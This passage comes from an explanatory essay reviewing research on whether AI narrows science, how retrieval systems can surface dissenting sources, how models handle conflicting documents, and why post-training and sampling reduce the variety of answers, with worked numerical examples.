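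A hit paper, unlike an InnoCentive prize, is no evidence that anyone was right, because other scientists may cite a paper in order to attack it. The data also include only papers that passed peer review. Reviewers may well be harder on outsiders, in which case the outsiders' papers that get published will be unusually good, and the data will leave out their many failed attempts. Patent examiners don't protect a discipline from outsiders in the way that scientific reviewers do, and for patents, distance had no significant link with success. *Adapting to LLMs* (2025), which reviews research on scientific outsiders, reports a less favourable result for them. It cites evidence that large changes of direction can reduce a scientist's impact. The two findings are compatible if a single visit to another field succeeds more often than a permanent move, but nobody seems to have tested this.

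Outsiders are probably also more likely to repeat mistakes that a field has already learned from. Scientists often don't publish failed experiments, so someone who reads only the literature may have no way to find out that an approach doesn't work, while insiders hear about it from colleagues. None of these studies measured how often newcomers waste a year this way.

### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

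If many useful ideas come from distant fields, it matters whether AI makes scientists more or less likely to explore those fields. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), since published in *Nature*, concluded that AI makes them less likely to do so. The researchers used a language model to identify papers that mention AI methods among 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it also became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

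To measure the range of topics, the researchers used embeddings, which place papers on similar subjects close together. They then drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from a field and calculated the "knowledge extent" of each sample:

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average position of the sample, so the knowledge extent is the distance from the centre to the furthest paper. Across 1,000 repetitions, the typical extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers, most likely because AI needs data and its users therefore work in areas where data are plentiful.

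Hao and colleagues also measured engagement, the share of possible pairs of papers citing the same earlier work in which one paper cites the other. Engagement was 22 per cent lower among papers that followed up AI research. This may matter more for error correction than the narrower range of topics, because people who work on the same problem without reading each other can't point out each other's mistakes. In Zollman's model, less contact had the advantage of preserving rival options, but these researchers probably all use the same few datasets, so their errors may be correlated anyway.

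The 4.63 per cent figure comes from comparing AI papers with other papers at equal sample sizes, so it can't show whether AI "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied", as the abstract states. Only 0.75 per cent of the papers used AI, and adding them to the rest doesn't remove any topics. Science as a whole gets narrower only if AI draws people away from subjects they would otherwise have studied, which this comparison doesn't measure. Papers about neural networks also share a vocabulary, which may place them closer together than their subjects alone would.

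The causal claims about careers are also uncertain, because ambitious scientists may simply adopt new tools sooner. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but they accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Much of the "AI" in the study is old. The most common methods include principal component analysis, a statistical technique that predates the computer. The results for language models are preliminary and provide little evidence about the AI agents that now plan and run experiments.

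AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, including many that nobody had examined in the laboratory, seems to have had the opposite effect. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to proteins that already had one. So far they see no such shift in early drug development. The rise in basic research fits the explanation that AI research follows data, because AlphaFold supplied data about the neglected proteins. A tool that fills gaps in the data may therefore widen research, even though one that only analyses existing data narrows it. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) calls the net effect on creativity theoretically ambiguous.

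James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, co-wrote the AI study, the drug-gene study, the study of expeditions and the Wikipedia study. These papers use different data, but if Evans and his collaborators favour an assumption about decentralised science, all four could share it. By the logic of the drug-gene study, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between four unconnected groups.

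### Hypotheses that nobody is about to think of

Evans has also worked on a remedy. C3S2, a Chicago research centre, summarised the AI study in *The Thrill of Surprise*, which calls for AI systems "tuned to surprise". An earlier paper, *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023), describes how to build something similar. Sourati and Evans observed that programs that search the literature for new materials or drugs usually ignore the scientists who wrote it. Their program takes the scientists into account, so it can estimate which ideas people are likely to have and, if required, avoid them.

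The program treats each paper as a link that joins its authors, the materials or drugs it covers and the properties it discusses. It then takes a long series of random walks through these links. An earlier version of the work, *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (2021), sets out the steps:

1. Start from a useful property, such as ferroelectricity (a built-in electric polarisation that a voltage can reverse).
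2. Pick a random paper that discusses it.
3. Pick a random author or material from that paper.
4. Pick another paper with the same author or material, and carry on in the same way.

Suppose a walk goes from ferroelectricity to a paper, then to one of its authors, and then to her paper on an oxide that nobody has tested for ferroelectricity. She knows about both, so she might well connect them, or mention the oxide to a colleague who does. The program treats each walk as a sentence and applies a standard method for learning which words occur near each other. If a material often appears near "ferroelectricity", scientists will probably connect the two soon. Walks rarely cross between literatures that have no scientists in common.

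Sourati and Evans reverse this preference to find ideas that the community is unlikely to reach. They look for materials whose published descriptions suggest that they would have the property, but which few scientists are in a position to connect with it. Their method acts as an artificial outsider by combining published findings that no person has combined. But it makes no observations of its own, so if those findings are wrong, its proposals will be too.

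Sourati and Evans tested the program's ordinary predictions by giving it only papers from before a certain date and checking whether scientists later reported the discoveries it predicted. This doesn't work for the unlikely proposals, because if nobody is going to think of an idea for decades, no paper will confirm it, however good it is. They therefore scored these proposals with theoretical calculations, such as estimates of a material's electrical properties from physics and, for drugs, maps of how proteins interact. A high score is a reason to run an experiment, not a substitute for one. The calculations also rely on accepted theory, so they are a poor way to find errors in it.

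Recent follow-up work has concentrated on forecasting, the part that is easier to check. *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reuses the original data and candidate lists, tries different ways of choosing the walks, and again judges the forecasts by what scientists later discovered. Better forecasts of this kind show more about where researchers are already heading than about what they are missing.

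Even a good proposal from a distant field has to interest someone enough to test it. In *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, research group leaders rated ideas for collaborations that a system called SciMuse had generated for them. They tended to find an idea less interesting the further the proposed partner's field was from their own. But every rater was one of the two proposed partners, so the ratings may reflect only a preference for familiar subjects. Testing this would require ratings of the same ideas from researchers with no part in the collaboration.

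## Can retrieval be made to look for dissenting sources?

Scientists who publish an unwelcome result still need people to find it, and people increasingly look for information by asking an AI system. A system that searches before it answers usually gives the model only a few documents. If those documents all agree, the model can't learn from them that anyone disagrees, however many dissenting pages are online.

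### Why search results repeat themselves

Older search programs rank documents by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words. Many newer ones compute an embedding for the question and for every passage, then rank the passages by their cosine similarity to the question. Both kinds score each passage separately. If a press release saying that inflation was 3 per cent scores 0.90 for the question "What was inflation last year?", news stories that copy it will score about 0.90 too. If the model receives five documents, all five may therefore repeat the same press release.

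In 1998 Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed a remedy called maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which is still in wide use. It picks documents one at a time. At each step it takes the document d with the highest value of

λ × Sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) × max Sim(d, s)

Here q is the question, and the last term is the similarity between d and the already chosen document s that it most resembles. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight relevance gets relative to novelty.

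Suppose λ is 0.5 and the system has already chosen document A, the official inflation report. Document B has a relevance of 0.88 and a similarity to A of 0.95, while document C has a relevance of 0.60 and a similarity to A of 0.20.

- B scores 0.5 × 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.95 = −0.035
- C scores 0.5 × 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20

MMR picks C, which is a good result if B is a news story that copies A. But suppose B is the online-shop group's report that inflation was 5 per cent, and C is a history of the statistical office. B disputes A's figure but covers the same year and goods, so its embedding is close to A's, and MMR drops the dissenting source in favour of a digression. Raising λ above about 0.73 would bring B back, but no setting of λ can distinguish a rebuttal from a copy of A with the same two scores, because MMR uses no other information about the documents.

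Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*. MMR does somewhat better in practice than the example suggests. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested it on 210 controversial questions, after planting accurate but one-sided material in the document collection. They scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. When the model was given the five most relevant documents, the average score was +0.37 with supporting material planted and −0.33 with opposing material. With MMR, the averages were +0.20 and −0.15. Choosing documents for variety of topic therefore brought some variety of stance, but about half of the tilt remained.

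MMR can also cost relevance. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports that it consistently lowered the quality of rankings in specialised collections.

### How often does search find both sides?

In *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, Chen and Choi (2024) collected 3,208 contentious questions, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good, from a debate website, a set of opposing arguments and American opinion surveys. Each question has a list of rival views, usually one for and one against, and GPT-4 wrote most of the lists. A search succeeds only if its top five documents together contain every view on the list, so five excellent arguments for the same side count as a failure.

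The best search method, an embedding model called NV-Embed-v2, succeeded on 39.5 per cent of questions when it searched a web snapshot of 906 million passages, 35.4 per cent when it searched pages from Google's top hundred results, and 17.9 per cent when it searched Wikipedia. Its top document in the web snapshot contained at least one of the listed views 71 per cent of the time, so it was much better at finding one view than at finding the opposing one.

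The missing views were mostly available. When Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 results from each of the other search methods, the pool covered every view for 89 per cent of questions with the web snapshot and 63 per cent with Wikipedia. These figures are probably too high, because a language model judged whether each document contained a view. Comparisons with human labels imply that roughly a third of its positive verdicts were wrong, and a pool of a few hundred documents creates many chances for such errors. Still, the gap between 40 and 89 per cent is large enough to suggest that ranking loses a lot of the dissent on the web.

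Chen and Choi also found that search results tend to support the claim in the query. When only one side turned up, it was usually the side that supported the proposition in the question. When they entered a statement instead of a question, the results shifted towards documents that agreed with it. They call this "retriever sycophancy", and it probably happens because a statement resembles documents that make the same claim. Someone who searches for "inflation was higher than the official figure" will tend to get pages that say so.

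### Searching from more than one side

One possible remedy for this tendency is to search separately for each view. Chen and Choi had GPT-4 write several views on a question, searched for each one and took the top documents from each search in turn. The share of questions with every view covered rose in six of the eight combinations of search method and collection they tried. MMR raised it in only four and reduced relevance in all eight. The gains from separate searches were modest, though. With one embedding model on the web snapshot, the share rose from 30.6 to 33.7 per cent.

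An older family of methods lists the aspects of a question beforehand and rewards documents that cover a neglected one. The best known is xQuAD, which Rodrygo Santos and colleagues published in 2010. It scores a document as

(1 − λ) P(d|q) + λ Σ P(a|q) P(d|a) Π (1 − P(s|a))

P(d|q) is the document's relevance to the question, P(a|q) is the importance of aspect a, and P(d|a) is how well the document covers that aspect. The sum runs over the aspects and the product over the documents already chosen. The better those documents cover an aspect, the closer the product gets to 0, so covering the same aspect again adds little to a document's score.

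Suppose the aspects are "the official rate" and "criticisms of the official rate", with equal weight, and that document A covers the first at 0.9 and the second not at all. Once A has been selected, a copy of it earns 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 for coverage. The online-shop report, which covers the criticisms at 0.9, earns 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45. This time the report ranks above the copy, but only because somebody listed criticisms as an aspect. If the aspects were food, energy and housing, five documents could cover all three and still all repeat the official figures. Santos and colleagues took their aspects from related searches suggested by search engines, which favours what people already know to ask about.

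STORM, which Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford published in 2024, gets its viewpoints from a language model. It writes Wikipedia-style articles in the following steps:

1. Find existing Wikipedia articles on similar subjects and extract their tables of contents.
2. Have the model use these to propose several kinds of writer, each with a different interest in the subject.
3. Have the model play each writer in turn and put questions to a simulated expert, whose answers come from web searches.
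4. Build an outline from the conversations and write the article.

A simulated trade unionist and a simulated central banker will ask different questions about inflation, so their searches find different pages. But because the viewpoints are modelled on existing Wikipedia articles, a viewpoint that Wikipedia tends to leave out may never be simulated.

*DIVERGE* (Hu, Tandon and Arora, 2026) describes a program that keeps track of what it has already covered. After each answer, the model names a viewpoint that is still missing, searches for it and writes another answer from the results. Hu and colleagues tested the program with four models on 200 open-ended questions, collecting ten answers to each. The ten answers were about twice as varied as ten that the same model wrote without searching, and their quality, as rated by a language model, fell by less than 2 per cent on average.

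Ordinary retrieval did not make the ten answers more varied and often made them less so. Giving the model a more diverse set of documents hardly helped. Wright and colleagues did measure a gain from retrieval, but they pooled answers to 200 different prompts on each topic, while Hu and colleagues repeated the same question. Repeating a question presumably brings back much the same pages, and the model bases its answers on them. Retrieval could therefore widen what people learn when they word their questions differently and narrow it when they all ask the same thing.

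The doubling also applies to ten answers taken together, but most users read only one. Hu and colleagues examined 30 of their program's weaker answers and found that 40 per cent had partly drifted away from what the user wanted and 17 per cent dwelt on side issues, so the digression problem recurs at this later stage.

Another approach is to draft an answer and then search for claims that contradict it. If the draft gives inflation as 3 per cent, searching for a rival claim, such as "online prices rose faster than the official index", should work better than searching for "inflation was not 3 per cent". The negated search may achieve little because adding "not" often barely changes an embedding, as the contradictory statements about Claude Shannon showed. The shift that Chen and Choi saw when they searched for opposing statements also supports using a rival claim. But the model can search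 only for rival claims that it can predict.

Searching in other languages avoids some of this guesswork. A Portuguese search about Brazilian inflation can find local reporting that an English search would rank low or miss, even if the query doesn't include a particular objection. The results may be no more independent, though, because newspapers in many countries translate the same agency stories.

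### Reserving places for each side

A system can also sort documents by stance before choosing among them. Yang and colleagues trained a small language model to label each document as supporting, opposing or neutral. They then filled the five places with the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. If the top 20 results had too few of one kind, the program searched down to rank 50.

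This quota reduced the average tilt from +0.37 to +0.15 when the planted documents were supportive, and from −0.33 to +0.04 when they were opposed. Telling the model to weigh both sides, without changing the documents, reduced the averages only to +0.26 and −0.29. An instruction can't supply arguments that the documents lack. Combining the quota with the instruction brought both averages close to zero.

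The quota clearly beat MMR only when the planted documents were opposed. In the other case, the difference between +0.15 and +0.20 could easily be chance. MMR let through slightly fewer planted documents than the quota in both cases, but its answers to the opposed set still tilted further, probably because the documents it selected instead didn't support the other side.

Individual answers could still have been one-sided despite an average near zero, since 105 answers firmly in favour and 105 firmly against would also average zero. In a test without planted documents, which is more relevant to everyday use, the quota and the instruction together raised the rating for coverage of arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, while the ratings for accuracy and support from sources hardly changed. GPT-5.4 gave these ratings, and two people who rated 50 pairs of answers also preferred the balanced ones.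 Labelling 20 documents took less than a tenth of a second on a graphics processor, so computing time is no great obstacle.

The bigger difficulty is knowing when to use a quota. The many answers to "What causes inflation?" don't divide into two sides. When the evidence has settled a question, reserving two places for each side creates false balance. For example, this quota could give deniers two out of five places on a question about the death toll at Jasenovac. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing questions with no widely accepted answer. A general-purpose system would first have to decide whether a question is still open, which may be what the outsider is disputing.

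### Matching the spread of opinion

Agrawal and colleagues at Amazon want retrieved documents to reflect how opinion is distributed. They surveyed 36 sets of test questions for RAG systems and found only one that tests how well a system summarises opinions. Most of the others are designed as if each question had a correct answer and disagreement were noise.

Their system does most of its processing before anyone asks a question. A language model reads each document, splits it by topic, and labels each part with the opinion expressed, how strong that opinion is, and some facts about the author. A seller's forum post that praises delivery times and complains about fees becomes two entries, so a search about fees can find the complaint.

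They measured success with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift needed to turn one distribution into another. Opinions ran from −30 (strongly negative) to +30 (strongly positive). If half the posts in a forum are at −20 and half at +20, but every retrieved post is at +20, half of the retrieved posts would have to move 40 points to match the forum, so the distance is 20. In the real seller forum, the new system reduced the distance from 8.87 to 7.24, or 18 per cent. For reviews of three hotels, the reductions ranged from 24 to 48 per cent.

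Five evaluators preferred the new system's answers in 79 per cent of 48 comparisons, but they were colleagues of the researchers. The tests covered only subjects on which opinion was already divided. Much of the benefit seems to come from splitting the documents. With one labelling model, splitting alone gave a wider spread of opinion than splitting plus labels.

Proportional representation helps a shop learn what its customers think, but it is a poor way to find errors. If one seller in a thousand has noticed that the fee calculator is wrong, a proportional sample of 20 posts has about a 2 per cent chance of including such a seller. Wikipedia's due weight policy has the same weakness.

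### What models do with a disagreement

An AI search engine can retrieve dissenting sources and still leave their views out of its answer. In *ConflictScore* (2026), Liu, Halfaker and colleagues report asking the AI search engine Perplexity in September 2025 whether everyone should get vaccinated. It replied that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone. Some of the pages it had retrieved described exceptions, such as people with severe allergies, but the answer left these out.

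The right response depends on why the sources disagree. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators classified the kind of conflict, if any, among the search results for each of 458 questions.

| What the sources show | Questions | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly |
| Compatible partial answers | 115 | Combine them |
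| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 | Report the disagreement neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Use the latest figure |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the false source |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash responded appropriately to 78 per cent of the questions without a conflict, but to only 36 per cent of those with conflicting opinions or findings. It tended to report one view, or several while strongly favouring one. When the researchers had it identify the kind of conflict before answering, success on conflicting opinions rose to 73 per cent. It reached 88 per cent when they supplied the correct label. Success on questions without a conflict fell slightly, to 75 per cent.

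These models date from mid-2025, but newer ones have similar trouble. Liu and colleagues gave three smaller models documents that disagreed on 100 contentious subjects and asked for short reports. About half of the claims in the reports were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Detailed instructions to hedge and mention conflicts made little difference, and slightly worsened the result for one model. This measure may be too harsh, however, because a sentence such as "the statistical office reports 3 per cent, but the online-shop group reports 5" can count as two contested claims even though it makes clear exactly what is in dispute.

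Pointing out specific conflicts worked better than general advice. In a second experiment, four models answered multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, saw which of their claims the documents contradicted, and answered again. Accuracy rose for all four. Among the questions with conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed five of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. One model correctly answered that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages said chewing it was illegal too.

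Repetition sways models even when it adds no new evidence. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that, when documents don't conflict, models give more weight to paraphrases of the same evidence than to separate pieces of evidence. Step-by-step reasoning didn't correct this. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), repeating a claim from a less credible source could overturn a model's preference for a more credible one. Prompts that drew attention to credibility and repetition reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

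Near-duplicates take places in the search results that a dissenting document could have had, and they outweigh any dissenting document that does get in. A system that retrieves four copies of the official inflation figure and one online-shop report should merge the copies before passing them to the model. It could then present the evidence as two sources that disagree, which is more accurate than four against one.

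### What AI search products cite

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches into Google over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI summaries. The summaries cited a wide range of sites. The five most cited sites accounted for 20 per cent of the citations, while the five most common sites on the first page of ordinary results accounted for 47 per cent of the links there. Almost 30 per cent of the cited sites didn't appear in the first-page results. The cited sites also had higher credibility ratings on average, 0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

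This is reassuring about quality, but the summaries could still be one-sided, because fifty reputable newspapers can all carry the same press release. The credibility ratings cover news sites that experts and members of the public have assessed, so a small research group's website may well have no rating.

Xu and colleagues also checked 98,020 claims in the summaries against the pages cited for them. The pages didn't support 11 per cent of the claims, including 1.4 per cent for which the cited pages contradicted each other. Contradictions may be rare because Google picks sources that agree, or because people were searching for uncontroversial things. About half of the searches concerned sport, and only 7.5 per cent of the political ones produced a summary.

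*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four AI search engines, leaves a deeper analysis of bias in the cited sources to later work. Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues did address one-sidedness in an earlier audit, DeepTRACE (2025). They tested AI search engines and research assistants on debate questions and found that the products often gave confident, one-sided answers.

Companies have changed these products a lot since then, and an updated audit could use Chen and Choi's method. For questions with known rival views, auditors would record which views appear in the cited pages and which appear in the answer. If a view is missing from the pages, the search needs fixing. If it is in the pages but not in the answer, the model left it out, and better search won't help.

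## Can a model be made to voice its less common answers?

If a model could have mentioned a view and didn't, the remedy has to change how it answers. Poetry gives an idea of how much a model can leave unused. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, collected about 1.1 million poems from 16 open models, in 15 forms and on 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 per cent of its poems, and the Ministral models opened 16.8 per cent of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Yet each model produced at least 9,800 different pairs of rhyming words, most of which it rarely used. The most common 1 per cent of pairs made up between 31 and 50 per cent of a model's rhymes, compared with 12 per cent in a collection of published human poems. That collection is far smaller and presumably better than average, so the comparison is rough.

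Researchers use the term "mode collapse" for a model's tendency to give the same few answers when many would be valid. This makes its poetry dull, but in answers about inflation it determines which theories most readers hear of.

### Why the familiar answer wins

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the people who rate answers during post-training. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have encountered before, and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. Raters may therefore prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias.

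A little mathematics shows why even a mild bias matters. Post-training of this kind has two aims, to earn high ratings and to stay close to the base model. For a given question, it looks for the probabilities π(y) of the possible answers y that maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_base)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the base model's, and β sets how heavily that movement counts. The solution is a standard result:

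π(y) ∝ π_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side must still be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer starts with its base probability and gains more the higher its reward r(y).

Zhang and colleagues then assume that the reward has two parts, the answer's real quality and a bonus for being typical. They measure typicality by the logarithm of the base model's own probability, with a weight α:

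r(y) = quality(y) + α log π_base(y)

Putting this into the solution turns the bonus into exp(α log π_base(y)/β), which is the same as π_base(y) to the power α/β. It combines with the π_base(y) already there:

π(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

Among equally good answers, the quality term cancels out. This leaves the base model's probabilities raised to a power greater than 1, which always favours the answer that was already most likely.

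Suppose a base model gives three equally good explanations of inflation with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, so each probability is raised to the power of 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their total, 0.160, gives new probabilities of about 78, 17 and 5 per cent. The least common explanation falls from one answer in five to about one in twenty, although no rater thought it was worse.

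Zhang and colleagues tested for this bias in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, both far too large to be chance.

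Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality, though. Typical prose may also be clearer, and raters are right to reward clarity. We also can't simply plug α into the formula to predict how much a real model will narrow, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

A view can disappear even if raters don't prefer familiar text. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that the same kind of training can turn a slight majority among raters into a strong preference in the model. If β is 0.1 and one of two equally probable opinions earns 0.2 more reward, its odds rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, and an even split becomes 88 to 12.

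### Where the variety goes

Typicality bias among raters can affect a model only once training uses their ratings, and much of the variety is already lost by then. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from Tulu 3, an open model, at each stage of training. The base model scored 45.4 per cent. The score fell to 20.8 per cent after training on example answers, then to 10.8 per cent after training on preferences between answers. So about 70 per cent of the loss came before the preference stage.

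Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this more thoroughly with Olmo 3. They compared a version that reasons before it answers (Think), one that answers directly (Instruct) and a set of models trained without example answers or preferences (RL-Zero). Each model answered every prompt 16 times, across 15 kinds of task. The figures are changes in diversity of meaning, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

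| Version | Example answers | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Which training stage most narrows a model's range of answers seems to depend on the data. Two other AI models wrote Think's example answers, and imitating only two sources probably narrowed its range. Instruct's training started from the already narrowed Think model, but its examples came from a wider mix of sources, and it typically regained about 40 per cent of what Think had lost. The 23 per cent that Instruct lost at the preference stage isn't direct evidence about human raters, since GPT models judged some of the answer pairs.

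Some of this narrowing is welcome, because a model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes. Think solved school maths problems on 93 per cent of attempts, compared with 56 per cent for the base model. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38 per cent of the drop in diversity remained on a set of short programming tasks and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions. The loss was especially steep on PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested questions of value, where outside perspectives matter most. Training on the example answers alone removed 78 per cent of the base model's diversity there.

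Readers may not notice the loss of variety, because in story writing Think's wording became much more varied than the base model's even as the variety of meaning fell by more than half.

When a model stops giving a view by default, that view may also become harder to get by asking for it. Dierking and colleagues trained three models towards one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism, using everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers. The models soon chose the trained side almost every time. With more training, they stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side, mostly on questions where they could no longer identify which answer expressed that side.

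The models had not permanently lost their knowledge of the other side. Dierking and colleagues gave the Llama models a little further training, only on recognising which answer fits which side. The models then followed instructions on over 90 per cent of new questions, up from near zero, and largely kept their trained default. The two tasks had similarly worded prompts, which may have helped. The original one-sided training was also much harsher than what companies do, and some models could still argue for the other side in their own words after they had stopped picking it from a list. But the result means developers shouldn't assume a view is available on request just because it was in the training data.

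### Turning up the randomness

The oldest way to get rarer answers is to change how the program picks words. The main setting is temperature, T. The program raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a lower one favours the most likely word, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even.

In theory, a temperature of 3 exactly undoes the cubing in the example above and restores the original 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But it also weakens the useful part of post-training. If post-training had multiplied a good answer's odds against a bad one by 1,000 for its higher quality, a temperature of 3 would cut that factor to 10. The program also applies temperature to one word at a time rather than to whole answers, which causes other problems.

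In the earlier invented example, "The main cause of inflation is" continues with "money" at 0.60, "demand" at 0.25, "energy" at 0.08 and "debt" at 0.04. Suppose thirty other words, at 0.001 each, make up the remaining 0.03. At a temperature of 2, the probability of "debt" rises from 4 to about 7 per cent, but the combined probability of the thirty other words rises from 3 to 35 per cent. If most of those words make no sense, about a third of the answers will go wrong at this word.

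Programs therefore usually cut off the tail, and there are several rules for where to cut:

- Top-k keeps a fixed number of words, so with k set to 3 "debt" is out.
- Top-p, the rule described earlier, also leaves "debt" out when p is 0.9.
- Min-p keeps every word that is at least a set fraction as probable as the top one. A fraction of 0.1 puts the bar at 0.06 and excludes "debt", while 0.05 puts it at 0.03 and lets "debt" in.

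All three rules rely on sensible words ranking above senseless ones. To test this, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, stopped a model partway through an answer, tried out candidates for the next word, and let the model finish each version in the most likely way. Another model then judged whether each result was valid. Valid and invalid words were mixed together in the ranking. In one story, lowering the cutoff kept adding valid words even tens of thousands of places down, along with many invalid ones. In the inflation example, "profits" might rank below a word that makes no sense, in which case no cutoff could admit "profits" without also admitting that word.

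Suppose that at m points in an answer, excluding nearly all the invalid words also excludes some fixed share of the valid continuations. Banayeeanzade and colleagues proved that any cutoff rule that reliably produces valid answers can then reach only a small fraction of all valid answers, and that this fraction shrinks exponentially as m grows. This holds even if the rule adjusts its cutoff from word to word. If a rule loses a fifth of the valid continuations at each point, it can still reach about 11 per cent of the valid answers after ten such points and about 1 per cent after twenty.

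The theorem measures validity as if the program drew evenly from the words it keeps. Real programs draw in proportion to probability, so low-ranked invalid words do less harm than the theorem implies, but low-ranked valid words also rarely appear. In a separate result, Banayeeanzade and colleagues find that even if every valid word ranked above every invalid one, a model's probabilities fall off so steeply that a temperature low enough to keep answers valid leaves most of the probability on a few words. Under some simplifying assumptions, as the required validity approaches 100 per cent, each point with a real choice at least halves the share of valid answers in effective use, so ten such points leave no more than about 0.1 per cent.

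The experiments covered 14 models from several families, and larger models did only slightly better. To see what a perfect filter would gain, the researchers restricted the first two steps of an answer to words already judged valid. Diversity reached 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p, each at its best settings. Scores varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

I wouldn't apply the theorem to every question. When the task was to name an American state, the valid words ranked first, and a cutoff set to the number of valid words worked perfectly. The tests of interleaving covered only three words, so the claim about long answers assumes the pattern continues. It probably does, since the trade-off got worse with each word.

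### Asking for more than one answer

Users of an ordinary chatbot usually can't change these settings, but they can change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers and a probability for each, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". In a stronger version, the user asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10.

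Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any request, so it answers a request for one joke with a well-worn joke and a request for a range of jokes with a range. They argue that this range resembles the distribution the base model learned. When they had Claude 4 Sonnet name American states with probabilities, the average probabilities were close to how often each state's name appears in a large public collection of training text.

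That result is impressive, but the method restores the web's proportions, in which California gets more weight than Wyoming because people write about it more. If few people on the web write about a theory of inflation, answers that match those proportions will rarely mention it either, though they will mention it more often than the post-trained model does.

Verbalized sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time did. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The post-trained Tulu 3 kept about 67 per cent of the base model's diversity with verbalized sampling, and 24 per cent when asked for one answer at a time.

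Much of the added variety from verbalized sampling may come from asking for several answers rather than from asking for their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For jokes, the average was 1.83 with the ordinary prompt, 2.93 with a plain request for a list and 3.01 with verbalized sampling, so asking for a list accounted for nearly all of the increase. For stories, asking for a list barely changed the average (2.76, against 2.74 with the ordinary prompt), but adding probabilities raised it to 3.06.

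A later comparison, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable. It scored each set of answers by adding up the quality of the distinct ones, as a percentage of the best possible total. On open-ended requests with 50 answers each, GPT-4o scored 11.0 when told simply to list every answer it could, 8.7 when the prompt also asked for probabilities, and 7.3 with the original verbalized sampling prompt. With the same three prompts, a small Llama model scored 10.0, 9.2 and 9.1. However, asking for probabilities helped the Llama model slightly on questions with short, fixed answers.

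The two studies used different measures. The method works best with strong models, so GPT-4o and a small Llama may be poor tests of it, and neither study tested the models people use now. For now, the safe advice is to ask for many answers and not to expect much from the probabilities.

Long lists also have drawbacks. Liu and colleagues found that quality fell as a list went on, and that answers were up to two-thirds shorter than when models gave them one at a time. A joke can still work at that length, but a theory of inflation cut to a phrase may not give the reader enough to check.

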